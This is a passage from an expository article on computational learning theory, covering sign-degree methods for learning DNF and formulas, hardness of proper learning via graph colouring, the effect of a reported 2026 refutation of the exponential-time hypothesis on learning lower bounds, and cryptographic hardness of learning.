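The learner only needs the polynomial for a given function to exist, and does not need to know how to construct it. Any proof that a class has low sign degree, however indirect, therefore also proves that the class is learnable.

Every k-CNF, for example, has sign degree at most k. The clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ fails exactly when (1 − x₁)x₂ = 1, so summing such products over all clauses counts the clauses that fail, and the formula is true when ½ minus this sum is positive. Every k-decision list also has sign degree at most k, because we can give earlier tests heavier weights, as when turning a 1-decision list into a halfspace. The theorem therefore gives the n^O(log s) bound for decision trees again. Hellerstein and Servedio note that the theorem is the only known way to reach the fastest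 running times for several richer classes.

### DNF formulas

Valiant asked in 1984 whether an efficient algorithm can learn DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, and the question is still open. *Learning DNF in Time 2^Õ(n^1/3)* (Klivans and Servedio, 2004) gives the best known algorithm and proves that a DNF with s terms has sign degree O(n^(1/3) log s).

Their proof begins with formulas whose terms have at most t literals. For each term, let y be the fraction of its literals that are true. If the term is true then y = 1, and otherwise y is at most 1 − 1/t. The proof needs a polynomial in y that is at least 2 when the term is true and stays between −1 and 1 when it is false. A simple power such as (1.01y)⁷⁰ does this for t = 100, but *Chebyshev polynomials* do it with a much lower degree. They stay between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, and beyond 1 they grow as fast as their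 degree allows. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 has the value 2.18 at 1.01, so applying it to 1.01y is enough for t = 100. In general, a degree of about √t is enough.

The construction then raises each term's polynomial to the power log₂(2s), rounded up, and adds the results. If no term is true, each of the s summands is at most 1, so the total is at most s. If some term is true, it contributes at least 2s and the others subtract at most s − 1, so the total is at least s + 1. The formula is therefore true exactly when the total exceeds s + ½, and the total is a polynomial of degree about √t × log s.

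Terms can have up to n literals, so this alone gives a degree of about √n × log s. To improve on it, Klivans and Servedio get rid of the long terms by testing variables. If p terms have at least t literals each, some variable appears in at least pt/n of them. Setting it to 0 makes the terms that contain it unnegated false, and setting it to 1 does the same for those that contain it negated, so one of the two values removes at least pt/(2n) long terms. This can happen only about (2n/t) ln s times before no long terms remain. It follows that the formula is equivalent to a decision list with tests of about (2n/t) ln s literals, in which each output is a DNF with short terms instead of a fixed bit. Heavier weights for earlier tests again combine everything into one polynomial, whose degree is roughly

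(n/t) × log s + √t × log s.

A larger t shortens the tests but raises the degree of the outputs. At t = n^(2/3) both parts are about n^(1/3) log s.

The running time is therefore 2^O(n^(1/3) log n log s), compared with 2ⁿ for a naive method. Two algorithms from the 1990s had exponents of roughly √n. The improvement is theoretical, since a polynomial of degree 10 in 1,000 variables can already have more than 10²³ products.

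A theorem in Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1968) shows that the method cannot go much further. Take a DNF with m terms, each an AND of its own 4m² variables, so that n = 4m³. Suppose a polynomial of degree d has the right sign on every input. Averaging it over all reorderings of the variables within each term preserves the signs, and the result depends only on the numbers of ones in the terms, a₁ to aₘ. Now set aᵢ = 4m² − (2i − 1 − u)², where u is a new variable. Exactly one term is true when u is an odd number from 1 to 2m − 1, and no term is true when u is an even number from 0 to 2m. The polynomial therefore changes sign 2m times as u increases from 0 to 2m, so its degree in u is at least 2m. The substitution at most doubled the degree, so d is at least m, which is about 0.63 × n^(1/3).

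This limits only algorithms that rely on sign degree. The parity of n variables has sign degree n, the highest possible, but Gaussian elimination learns it in polynomial time. Hellerstein and Servedio combined the two approaches by using decision lists whose outputs are functions instead of bits. Their algorithm learns modulo-2 polynomials with s terms of any length in time 2^O(√(n log s) × log n).

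### Larger formulas and several halfspaces

Hellerstein and Servedio asked in 2007 whether every formula of size s built from AND, OR and NOT has sign degree O(√s), where size is the total number of times variables appear in the formula. Lee (2009), in *A note on the sign degree of formulas*, proved that the sign degree is at most √s, so formulas of size s are learnable in time n^O(√s).

The proof uses quantum computing, but the learning algorithm is classical. If a quantum algorithm makes q queries to its input, the probability that it outputs 1 is a polynomial of degree at most 2q in the input bits. If the algorithm computes a function correctly with probability above ½ on every input, that polynomial minus ½ is positive when the function is 1 and negative when it is 0. Quantum algorithms can evaluate a formula of size s with about √s queries, up to a logarithmic factor.

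Lee removed this factor by replacing every variable of a formula f of size s with a fresh copy of f, and repeating until there were k levels. The size becomes sᵏ, and Lee showed that the sign degree becomes at least the kth power of the original. The quantum bound for the large formula is about √(sᵏ) times smaller factors. Taking kth roots bounds the sign degree of f by √s, because the kth root of those factors tends to 1 as k grows. No bound of this kind can be lower for all s, because a formula of size s can compute the parity of √s variables when √s is a power of two.

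For formulas of size n, the running time is 2^O(√n log n). Once the formula size reaches n², the bound is no better than that of exhaustive search.

A single halfspace has sign degree 1, but Alexander Sherstov showed that the AND of two halfspaces with exponentially large weights can have sign degree proportional to n, where the maximum is n. Adam Klivans, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio proved in 2004 that the AND of k halfspaces has sign degree O(k log k log W) when each halfspace has whole-number weights whose absolute values add up to at most W. The AND of two halfspaces with polynomially large weights can therefore be learned in time n^O(log n).

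Constant-depth circuits are much harder to learn. DNF formulas are circuits of depth 2, and Servedio knows of no distribution-free algorithm for depth 3 that is more than slightly faster than 2ⁿ. Sherstov and Pei Wu proved that the sign degree can be about n^(1/2) at depth 3 and n^(3/5) at depth 4, and the exponent approaches 1 as the depth grows. In *Low-Degree Learning from Localization Schemes*, Chandrasekaran, Gaitonde and colleagues (2026) recall that circuits of any fixed depth can be learned in quasi-polynomial time if the inputs are uniform.

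### Juntas

For k-juntas, the best distribution-free method is close to exhaustive search. The learner checks every set of k variables for two examples that agree on those k bits but have different labels. If there is no such pair, the learner takes the hypothesis's table of values from the sample and fills in any missing entries arbitrarily. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 275 examples are enough for k = 3, but there are about 166 million sets to check. For k = 10, about 7,700 examples are enough, but the number of sets rises to 2.6 × 10²³.

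*Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) describes learning juntas as an illustration of the difficulty of handling many irrelevant attributes. A learner cannot always find the relevant variables one at a time, because a relevant variable may be independent of the label when considered alone. For example, if the target is x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ and the inputs are uniform, the label is independent of any two of these variables, and a pattern appears only when the learner considers all three together.

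For uniform inputs, Gregory Valiant's *Finding Correlations in Subquadratic Time, with Applications to Learning Parities and Juntas* partly gets around this by using fast matrix multiplication to find correlated pairs without comparing every pair. *A Faster Algorithm Enumerating Relevant Features over Finite Fields* (2019) gives the resulting time for juntas as about n^(ωk/4), where n^ω is the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices. Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that OpenAI's October 2026 release lowered ω to 2.25. This reduces the junta time from about n^(0.59k) to n^(0.56k). Even ω = 2, the smallest possible value, would only reduce it to n^(k/2).

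For arbitrary distributions, the argument that n^Ω(k) time is unavoidable assumed the exponential-time hypothesis. OpenAI's models have since disproved this hypothesis; *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) covers the announcement. The disproof removes the argument but does not supply a faster algorithm.

### The best known running times

The table shows the best distribution-free running times as of December 2026, for fixed ε and δ. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the October release, and none gives a faster distribution-free learner for these classes. Apart from the slight savings for depth-3 circuits, every bound in the table dates from 2009 or earlier.

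| Class | Best known time | Feature that the algorithm uses |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions, disjunctions | polynomial | A strictest (or loosest) rule fits the data |
| k-CNF, k-DNF, k-term DNF | n^O(k) | Short clauses or terms can serve as variables |
| k-decision lists | n^O(k) | Some valid next rule is always visible in the sample |
| Decision trees with s leaves | n^O(log s) | Some leaf has a short path |
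| Parities | polynomial | Examples are linear equations |
| Modulo-2 polynomials of degree k | n^O(k) | Linear equations over products of bits |
| Modulo-2 polynomials with s terms | 2^O(√(n log s) × log n) | A few tests remove the long terms |
| Halfspaces | polynomial | Examples are linear inequalities |
| DNF with s terms | 2^O(n^(1/3) log n log s) | Sign degree O(n^(1/3) log s) |
| Formulas of size s | n^O(√s) | Sign degree at most √s |
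| ANDs of k halfspaces of weight W | n^O(k log k log W), or n^O(√W log k) if that is smaller | Low sign degree when weights are small |
| k-juntas | about nᵏ | Few sets of k variables when k is small |
| Polynomial-size circuits of depth 3 | slightly below 2ⁿ | No strong feature known |

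## Why the required form of the answer can make learning hard

The elimination algorithm learns any 3-term DNF target in polynomial time, but it outputs a 3-CNF, which may have thousands of clauses. A user might prefer a 3-term DNF because it is easier to read. Pitt and Valiant proved that no efficient algorithm can always provide one unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. (NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer.) The targets are the same in both cases, so the difficulty comes from the form of the answer.

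### Colouring a graph with three terms

The proof starts from a problem about graphs. A *graph* consists of vertices and edges, and each edge joins two vertices. A *3-colouring* gives every vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-colouring is *NP-complete*, which means that it is in NP and that a fast algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in NP.

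Given a graph with vertices 1 to n, we write down labelled examples of n bits each:

- for each vertex i, a positive example with 0 in position i and 1 everywhere else;
- for each edge between i and j, a negative example with 0 in positions i and j and 1 everywhere else.

| Graph | Positive examples | Negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 011, 101, 110 | 001, 010, 100 |
| Complete graph on four vertices | 0111, 1011, 1101, 1110 | 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 |

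*Some 3-term DNF fits all these examples exactly when the graph has a 3-colouring.*

Suppose first that the graph has a colouring in red, green and blue. Let the red term be the AND of the variables of all vertices that are not red, and define the green and blue terms in the same way. The positive example for a red vertex has its only 0 at that vertex, and the red term leaves out that vertex's variable, so it is true. A negative example has its two 0s at the ends of an edge, so it could satisfy the red term only if both ends were red, which the colouring forbids.

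In the triangle, we can colour vertex 1 red, vertex 2 green and vertex 3 blue. The formula is then

(x₂ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₂),

which is true when at least two of the three bits are 1. It fits all six examples.

Suppose some 3-term DNF fits the examples. We call its terms red, green and blue, and colour each vertex after a term that its positive example satisfies. If an edge joined two vertices i and j of the same colour, a single term would be true on both their positive examples. That term cannot contain xᵢ or xⱼ, because each of these is 0 in one of the two examples. It cannot contain a negated variable either, because every variable is 1 in at least one of them. Its literals are therefore all unnegated variables other than xᵢ and xⱼ, so they are all 1 in the edge's negative example. The formula would label that example 1, so it would not fit the examples.

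The complete graph on four vertices has an edge between every two vertices, so it needs four colours. It gives four positive examples, and if a formula with three terms is true on all four, one of its terms must be true on two of them, say 0111 and 1011. That term can contain only x₃ and x₄, so it is also true on 0011, which is a negative example. Therefore no 3-term DNF fits all ten examples.

A fast proper learner for 3-term DNF would therefore solve the colouring problem. For instance, a graph with 100 vertices and 300 edges gives 400 examples. We run the learner with ε = 1/500 on examples drawn uniformly at random from these 400. Each has probability 1/400, so a hypothesis with error at most 1/500 is right on all of them. If the graph has a 3-colouring, the learner will probably output a 3-term DNF that fits all the examples, and we can read a colouring from it. If the graph has no 3-colouring,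 no 3-term DNF fits, so the learner will either output one that gets some example wrong or exceed its time limit, in which case we stop it.

This procedure is randomised, never wrongly reports a colouring, and finds one with good probability if one exists. Problems with polynomial-time algorithms of this kind form the class RP, so an efficient proper learner would imply RP = NP. Pitt and Valiant needed an assumption such as RP ≠ NP. If P = NP, every problem in NP has a fast deterministic algorithm, and a learner could quickly find a fitting formula for almost any reasonable class.

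The theorem also covers formulas with two terms. Colouring a graph with two colours is easy, so Pitt and Valiant replaced the edges with larger sets of vertices and asked for a two-colouring in which every set contains both colours. Each set gives a negative example with 0s at all its members, and the rest of the argument is the same.

### A larger hypothesis class

The same examples are easy to fit with a 3-CNF. For any graph, the AND of the clauses xᵢ ∨ xⱼ for all edges fits them. A positive example has only one 0, so it satisfies every clause, and the negative example for an edge makes that edge's clause false. For the complete graph on four vertices, the formula has six clauses and is true when at least three of the four bits are 1. Since a 3-CNF fits the examples whether or not the graph has a 3-colouring, finding such a formula doesn't help solve the colouring problem.

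Learning with the larger hypothesis class, 3-CNFs, requires more examples. There are at most 3³⁰⁰ 3-term DNFs on 100 bits, so the counting bound gives about 3,300 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For 3-CNFs, which can use any of about 1.3 million clauses, the same bound gives about 9.1 million examples. Elimination then checks clauses against examples at most about 10¹³ times, which one computer can do within a day. A learner that tried every 3-term DNF would need far fewer examples but would have to check about 10¹⁴³ formulas.

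A class can thus be hard to learn properly even though a larger class is easy. Conjunctions are easy to learn properly, 3-term DNFs are hard, and 3-CNFs, which include both, are easy. Similarly, Pitt and Valiant showed that threshold rules with weights of 0 or 1, such as "at least 5 of these 12 features", are hard to learn properly. Yet a learner can use linear programming to properly learn the larger class of all halfspaces. Restricting the weights to 0 and 1 makes the set of solutions non-convex, because the average of 0 and 1 is ½, which is not allowed.

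The colouring argument depends on a strict limit on the number of terms. If the formula may have one term per vertex, fitting the examples is trivial, because the AND of all variables except xᵢ is true on the example for vertex i and false on every negative example. For polynomial-size DNFs, however, Misha Alekhnovich, Mark Braverman and colleagues (2009) showed in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes* that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn the class if it must output a DNF, even one with more terms than the target, or an OR of halfspaces.

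They also showed that no efficient algorithm can learn decision trees of size s if it must output a tree of size at most sᵏ, for any constant k. This result depends on a stronger assumption, that some problems in NP take more than 2^(n^ε) time for a certain constant ε below 1.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved a similar theorem for a neural network of three threshold gates. Deciding whether some choice of weights fits a given set of examples is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, this result concerns fitting one kind of network and does not imply that prediction is hard for a learner that can output other rules.

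### When saving time requires more data

The two figures for 3-term DNFs are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a fast learner needs more data than a slow one. Blumer and colleagues suggested in 1989 that there might be general trade-offs between running time and the amount of data, and Scott Decatur, Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron later constructed classes with such a trade-off under cryptographic assumptions. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025) obtained such a trade-off from the hardness of NP, and their lower bound holds whatever form the hypothesis takes.

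Their construction is easiest to follow for *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given formula true. Each formula φ defines one concept, whose inputs are pairs (ψ, i) of a formula and a position. The concept outputs 0 whenever ψ differs from φ. On the pair (φ, i), it outputs the ith bit of an encoding of the first input that satisfies φ, or 0 if no input satisfies φ. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so a computer given nearly all the encoded bits can quickly recover the satisfying input.

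The VC dimension of this class is 1, because no concept outputs 1 on two pairs with different formulas, and two pairs with the same formula have at most two of the four possible label patterns. A slow learner needs only a few examples. One positive example reveals φ, and the learner can then search for the satisfying input. If it sees no positive example, it can output "always 0", which is accurate enough. A fast learner can avoid the search by collecting enough examples to see most of the code and storing their labels.

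To see why a fast learner cannot learn from few examples, suppose we want to know whether φ is satisfiable. We choose m random positions i and try all 2ᵐ ways of labelling the pairs (φ, i). If φ is satisfiable, one of these labellings is correct, and the learner uses it to produce a hypothesis that is right on nearly all of the code. Decoding the hypothesis gives a satisfying input, which is easy to check. If m is 10 log₂ n, there are only n¹⁰ labellings, so a polynomial-time learner that needed so few examples would let us solve satisfiability in randomised polynomial time.

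The exact theorem replaces satisfiability by harder problems. NTIME(p(n)) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in time O(p(n)). For every function p(n) ≥ n that meets a mild technical condition, there is a class C of VC dimension 1 with these properties:

1. For every ε, an algorithm learns C to error ε from O(1/ε) examples in time 2^O(p(n)).
2. If an algorithm learns C to a certain constant error from m(n) examples in time t(n), then every problem in NTIME(p(n)) has a randomised algorithm, with one-sided error, that runs in time 2^O(m(n)) × t(n) log t(n) × a polynomial in p(n).
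3. For every ε, an algorithm learns C to error ε using O(p(n)/ε) examples and O(p(n)/ε) time.

Every concept in C is also a decision tree of size O(p(n)), so the rules themselves are simple.

One consequence is a new way to state the question of whether RP = NP. Pitt and Valiant had observed that if RP = NP, nearly every commonly studied class has a polynomial-time learner that uses O(d) examples, where d is the VC dimension. Blanc and colleagues proved the converse, that if RP ≠ NP, some class of the same general kind has no polynomial-time learner whose number of examples depends only on d, even if that number is allowed to grow as fast as 2 to the power 2ᵈ.

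By property 3, C is easy to learn when data are plentiful, so the theorem does not show hardness in that case. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found strong evidence that standard reductions from NP-hard problems cannot prove hardness for learners that have unlimited examples and can output any hypothesis. Hardness proofs for these learners use cryptographic and related assumptions instead.

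### The refutation of the exponential-time hypothesis

RP ≠ NP implies only that some learners take more than polynomial time. To show how much more, researchers often assumed the *exponential-time hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT (the satisfiability problem for 3-CNF formulas) on n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time. Learning algorithms may use random choices, so theorems about them usually assume that this bound also holds for randomised algorithms.

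On October 26, 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of its algorithm as

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The ratio of log log n to √log n tends to 0, so for every c the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn). The algorithm is deterministic, so the randomised version of the hypothesis is false too. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published a day later, gives a separate refutation by an internal Claude model, with a computer-checked proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that a simpler one had appeared by late November.

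The ratio shrinks very slowly. Ignoring constants, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's parameters that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, so it is faster only on inputs too large for any computer to store.

The refutation still matters for theory. A theorem of the form "if ETH holds, no learner is faster than this" remains true, but because ETH is false, the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow points out. Results that assume only RP ≠ NP, including the theorems about 3-term DNFs and general DNFs and the equivalence of Blanc and colleagues, are unaffected because the new algorithm takes far more than polynomial time. The 2009 result on decision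 trees is also unaffected, because the new algorithm does not run in time 2^(n^ε) for any fixed ε below 1.

An older conjecture can replace ETH in many proofs. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH), which states that for every constant ε > 0 no algorithm decides satisfiability for CNF formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues proved in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of L. SH excludes a running time of 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT but allows 2^(n/log n), so the new algorithms are consistent with it. They also showed that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under SH, with a slightly smaller exponent.

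### Which learning bounds survive

Blanc and colleagues assumed randomised ETH to prove their sharpest trade-off. They gave a class that is easy to learn from O(n) examples, but any learner limited to δn examples, for some constant δ, takes 2^Ω(n) time (at least 2 to the power of some constant times n) to learn it. Their theorem still gives a slightly weaker trade-off under the randomised version of SH. A learner that used at most n^0.99 examples and 2^(n^0.99) time would decide satisfiability for formulas of length n in time 2^O(n^0.99), which would contradict SH.

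To separate O(1) examples from an arbitrary polynomial p(n), they also assumed that some problems in NTIME(p(n)) take 2^Ω(p(n)) time even for randomized algorithms. That assumption has failed too. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new algorithm solves every problem in NTIME(T) in time 2^O(T (log log T)³/√log T).

*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) was published three months before the refutation. The target is a monotone formula of size n on n bits, and the learner must output a monotone circuit, which may be much larger than the target. The paper proves that this takes n^Ω(log n) time under randomised ETH. The proof turns a 3-CNF formula F into a source of labelled examples. If F is satisfiable, a small monotone formula fits the examples perfectly. Otherwise, no monotone circuit of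 the permitted size predicts the labels appreciably better than guessing. The learner's success or failure therefore shows whether F is satisfiable.

The examples have about 2^O(√N) bits, so N is roughly (log n)², and a running time of 2^Ω(N) for 3-SAT becomes n^Ω(log n) for learning. The construction does not depend on ETH, so it can be combined with randomised SH. A learner that took n^((log n)^0.9) time would solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(N^0.95), which would contradict randomised SH. The same holds for any exponent below 1 in place of 0.9, so randomised SH gives almost the same lower bound as ETH.

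A lower bound for decision trees is harder to avoid. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2022) assumes randomised ETH and considers learners that must output a DNF. According to *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023), it shows that no such learner runs in time n^Õ(log log s), where the tilde hides smaller factors, when the target is a DNF or decision tree of size s, or even a junta with log s relevant variables. Bshouty extended this result to monotone targets.

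SH is too weak to prove a bound so close to polynomial. A reduction can prove a bound of n^(log log n) from ETH by turning a formula of length L into a learning problem on about n = 2^(L/log L) bits, since n^(log log n) is then about 2^L. But SH does not rule out solving satisfiability in 2^(L/log L) time, which is no longer than it takes to write down one example.

A finer hypothesis might be enough to rule out polynomial-time learning. According to Brunner and colleagues, Xiaoyu Li proposed, in a note on what the refutation means for learning theory, that no randomised algorithm decides CNF satisfiability in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms disprove this for c below ½ and leave it open for larger c. If the hypothesis holds for c = 0.6, the reduction just described would give a lower bound of n^((log log n)^0.4), which still grows faster than any polynomial.

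For problems with a separate parameter k, such as learning k-juntas, Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines another replacement for ETH. The assumption in the title states that no algorithm can find k vertices in a graph that are all joined to one another in time F(k) × nᶜ, for any computable function F and any constant c that does not depend on k. Molter uses it to recover many bounds for graph problems. But the assumption is not known to rule out a running time such as n^√k, so on its own it would not restore the lost n^Ω(k) bound for juntas.

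A cryptographic assumption gives a stronger bound for decision trees than the one that was lost. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) assumes that solving systems of linear equations with small random errors, known as learning with errors (LWE), is very hard. Under this assumption, no algorithm learns decision trees with at most n leaves on n bits in time 2^O((log n/log log n)^(2β)), where β is a constant between ½ and 1 that depends on how hard LWE is. This bound exceeds n^(log log n) for large n and applies to learners that may output any kind of hypothesis.

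## Classes believed to defeat every efficient learner

Most of the hardness results so far depend on restricting the form of the learner's hypothesis. Researchers believe that some richer classes have no efficient learner, even one allowed to output any rule that is quick to evaluate. The evidence always relies on an unproved assumption, because an unconditional proof would also prove that P ≠ NP.

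If P = NP, all polynomial-size circuits would be efficiently learnable. Given a labelled sample, a learner could first test whether any circuit of at most s gates fits it. This problem is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked quickly against the examples, so the learner could solve it in polynomial time. If no circuit fits, the learner tries a larger s. If one does, the learner finds a description of a fitting circuit one bit at a time, starting by testing whether any such description begins with 0. For a circuit of 100 gates on 20 input bits, this takes about 1,780 tests. By the counting bound, a fitting circuit of polynomial size is accurate once the sample is large enough.

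Nobody knows whether P = NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 2026), Fortnow writes that there are no good approaches to the problem and does not expect a proof within a lifetime, "by man or machine".

Even assuming P ≠ NP would probably not be enough to prove that a class defeats every efficient learner, because the hard instances of NP-complete problems might be rare. A learner draws its examples at random, so the proofs require a problem whose random instances are typically hard.

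### Pseudo-random functions

A *pseudo-random function family* contains one function fₛ for each n-bit key s. Anyone who has the key can compute fₛ(x) quickly. If the key is random, an efficient algorithm without it cannot tell fₛ from a function whose values are chosen at random, even if it can ask for the function's value at any inputs it chooses.

No efficient algorithm can learn a family of pseudorandom functions, because we could use such a learner to tell whether a given function f, say on 100 bits, came from the family or was chosen at random from all functions.

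1. We run the learner with ε = 0.1 on random inputs, asking for the value of f at each one.
2. We test its hypothesis on 100 new random inputs.
3. If f belongs to the family, the hypothesis is probably right on at least 90% of all inputs. It will then almost certainly get at least 75 of the 100 right.
4. If the values of f came from coin tosses, the hypothesis can only guess on inputs that the learner has not met. Even after a million examples, a new input is one of them with probability below 10⁻²⁴. Guessing gets 75 or more right about three times in ten million.

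By the counting bound, 724 examples are enough for 100-bit keys at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so the only difficulty is finding a key that fits them.

Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed in 1986 how to construct these functions from a *pseudo-random generator*, a fast program that stretches n random bits into 2n bits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. To compute fₛ(x), we run the generator on the key s and keep the left half of the output if the first bit of x is 0, or the right half if it is 1. We then run the generator on that half, use the second bit of x to choose a half of the new output, and continue through all n bits of x. The first bit of the final string is fₛ(x). The possible paths form a tree with 2ⁿ leaves, but computing one value takes only n runs of the generator.

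Later work showed that we can build a suitable generator from any *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but which no efficient algorithm can invert on more than a negligible fraction of random outputs. If one-way functions exist, therefore, no efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size circuits. Valiant pointed to this cryptographic evidence in 1984. The result is unusually strong because it holds even when the learner can choose its own inputs and is tested only on uniformly random ones.

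It implies less about simpler classes, because the circuits for fₛ may be large and deep. Servedio describes two results that address simpler classes by assuming that factoring is hard. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built pseudo-random functions from circuits of majority gates with only five layers. Michael Kharitonov showed that the quasi-polynomial algorithm for constant-depth circuits on uniform inputs is close to the best possible, if factoring takes some subexponential amount of time. Conversely, because that algorithm exists, constant-depth circuits cannot compute pseudo-random functions that are secure against quasi-polynomial-time attacks.

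### Learning as codebreaking

In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant found hard targets in much simpler classes by treating the learner as an eavesdropper. In *public-key cryptography*, Alice publishes a procedure for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key secret. Bob uses the procedure to send her a message, and Eve intercepts the encrypted version.

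Eve also has the published procedure, so she can encrypt messages of her own. Each encrypted message, paired with the original, is a labelled example of Alice's decryption function. If an efficient algorithm could learn this function from examples, Eve could train it on her own messages and then read Bob's. So if the code is secure, the decryption function is hard to learn, even though it has a small circuit because Alice can compute it efficiently.

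Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob meet beforehand to agree on a long list of random bits. No small circuit computes the list, so it does not give a fair learning problem.

The RSA cryptosystem is one example. Alice picks two large primes p and q and publishes their product N and an exponent e. Bob encrypts a number x as y = xᵉ mod N, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. From p and q, Alice can work out a secret exponent d such that yᵈ mod N = x. If p = 5, q = 11 and e = 3, then N = 55 and d = 27. Bob encrypts 8 as 8³ = 512, which leaves remainder 17, and Alice recovers 8 by computing 17²⁷ mod 55.

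Concepts have yes/no outputs, so Kearns and Valiant use only the last binary digit of x, which shows whether x is odd. The example from Bob's message is then the input 17 with label 0. Anyone with an algorithm that always predicts this bit correctly can recover the whole message. Multiplying y by 2ᵉ gives the encryption of 2x mod N. If x is below N/2, then 2x mod N is just 2x, which is even. Otherwise it is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. Eve therefore learns from one prediction which half of the range contains x, and she can keep halving the range by repeating the doubling. For x = 8, the numbers 2x, 4x and 8x leave remainders 16, 32 and 9 on division by 55. The first two are even and the third is odd, so x lies between 6.875 and 13.75.

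Werner Alexi and colleagues proved in 1988 that predicting the decryption bit only slightly better than chance is also enough to break RSA, though the procedure is more complicated. Learning to predict the bit even this well is therefore as hard as breaking RSA.

### Putting part of the work into the input

The usual way to compute 17²⁷ mod 55 is by repeated squaring, which gives 17, 14, 31, 26 and 16 for the exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, Alice multiplies 17, 14, 26 and 16 and gets 8 mod 55. For an N of 2,048 bits, this takes about two thousand squarings, each depending on the one before, so the obvious circuit is very deep.

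Kearns and Valiant include the squares in the input. The example becomes the list 17, 14, 31, 26, 16, 36, together with N and e, and its label is still 0. This does not help Eve, who can compute the squares from y and N herself. But it makes the target much simpler, since decryption now only has to multiply certain numbers from the list, and Alice's secret exponent determines which ones for every example. Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover showed that a circuit whose depth is proportional to log n can do this. For primes of ℓ bits, the inputs grow to 4ℓ² + 8ℓ + 2 bits, which is still polynomial in ℓ. For 1,024-bit primes, that is about 4.2 million bits.

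Servedio compares this with feature expansion. For k-CNF, the extra variables make the target easy to learn, but here they turn a deep circuit into a shallow one that is just as hard to learn.

Circuits of logarithmic depth compute the same functions as formulas of polynomial size, so if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn polynomial-size formulas, whatever form its hypothesis takes. Kearns and Valiant proved the same result for threshold circuits of constant depth and for *finite automata*, machines that read a string from left to right and store only their current state, which is one of a limited number. They also gave versions that assume only that factoring is hard for products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

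The result even applies to formulas of AND and OR gates in which no variable appears twice. A learner for such formulas could learn any polynomial-size formula if each example were expanded to include enough copies of every input bit and its negation for each occurrence of a variable to have its own copy. A class can therefore be much harder to learn under arbitrary distributions than its rules suggest.

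In 2009, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov applied the same approach to a cryptosystem based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Its decryption function is an AND of conditions on degree-2 polynomials, which become halfspaces after feature expansion. If the cryptosystem is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn ANDs of nᶜ halfspaces for any constant c > 0, although linear programming learns a single halfspace in polynomial time.

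### Random constraint problems

Another approach starts with random formulas instead of codes. A random 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of three randomly chosen literals. Any given input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the chance that some input satisfies all of them is at most 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100,000. So nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable, but proving this for a particular formula seems hard.

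An algorithm *refutes* random formulas if it outputs "unsatisfiable" for most of them and almost never does so for a satisfiable formula. In 2002 Uriel Feige conjectured that no efficient algorithm refutes random 3-SAT formulas when the number of clauses is a large constant times the number of variables.

Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz showed in 2016 how to turn a learner for DNF formulas into a refutation algorithm. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (Li, Ren and Zhong, 2026) gives the equivalent construction for CNFs. The construction starts with a k-SAT formula φ on n variables.

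1. Split the clauses of φ into blocks of t clauses each.
2. Toss a coin for each block. On heads, keep the block and give it the label 1. On tails, replace it with t new random clauses and give it the label 0.
3. Write each block as a string of 2nt bits, which record which of the 2n literals appear in each of its t clauses.
4. Train the learner on some of the labelled strings and test its hypothesis on the others.

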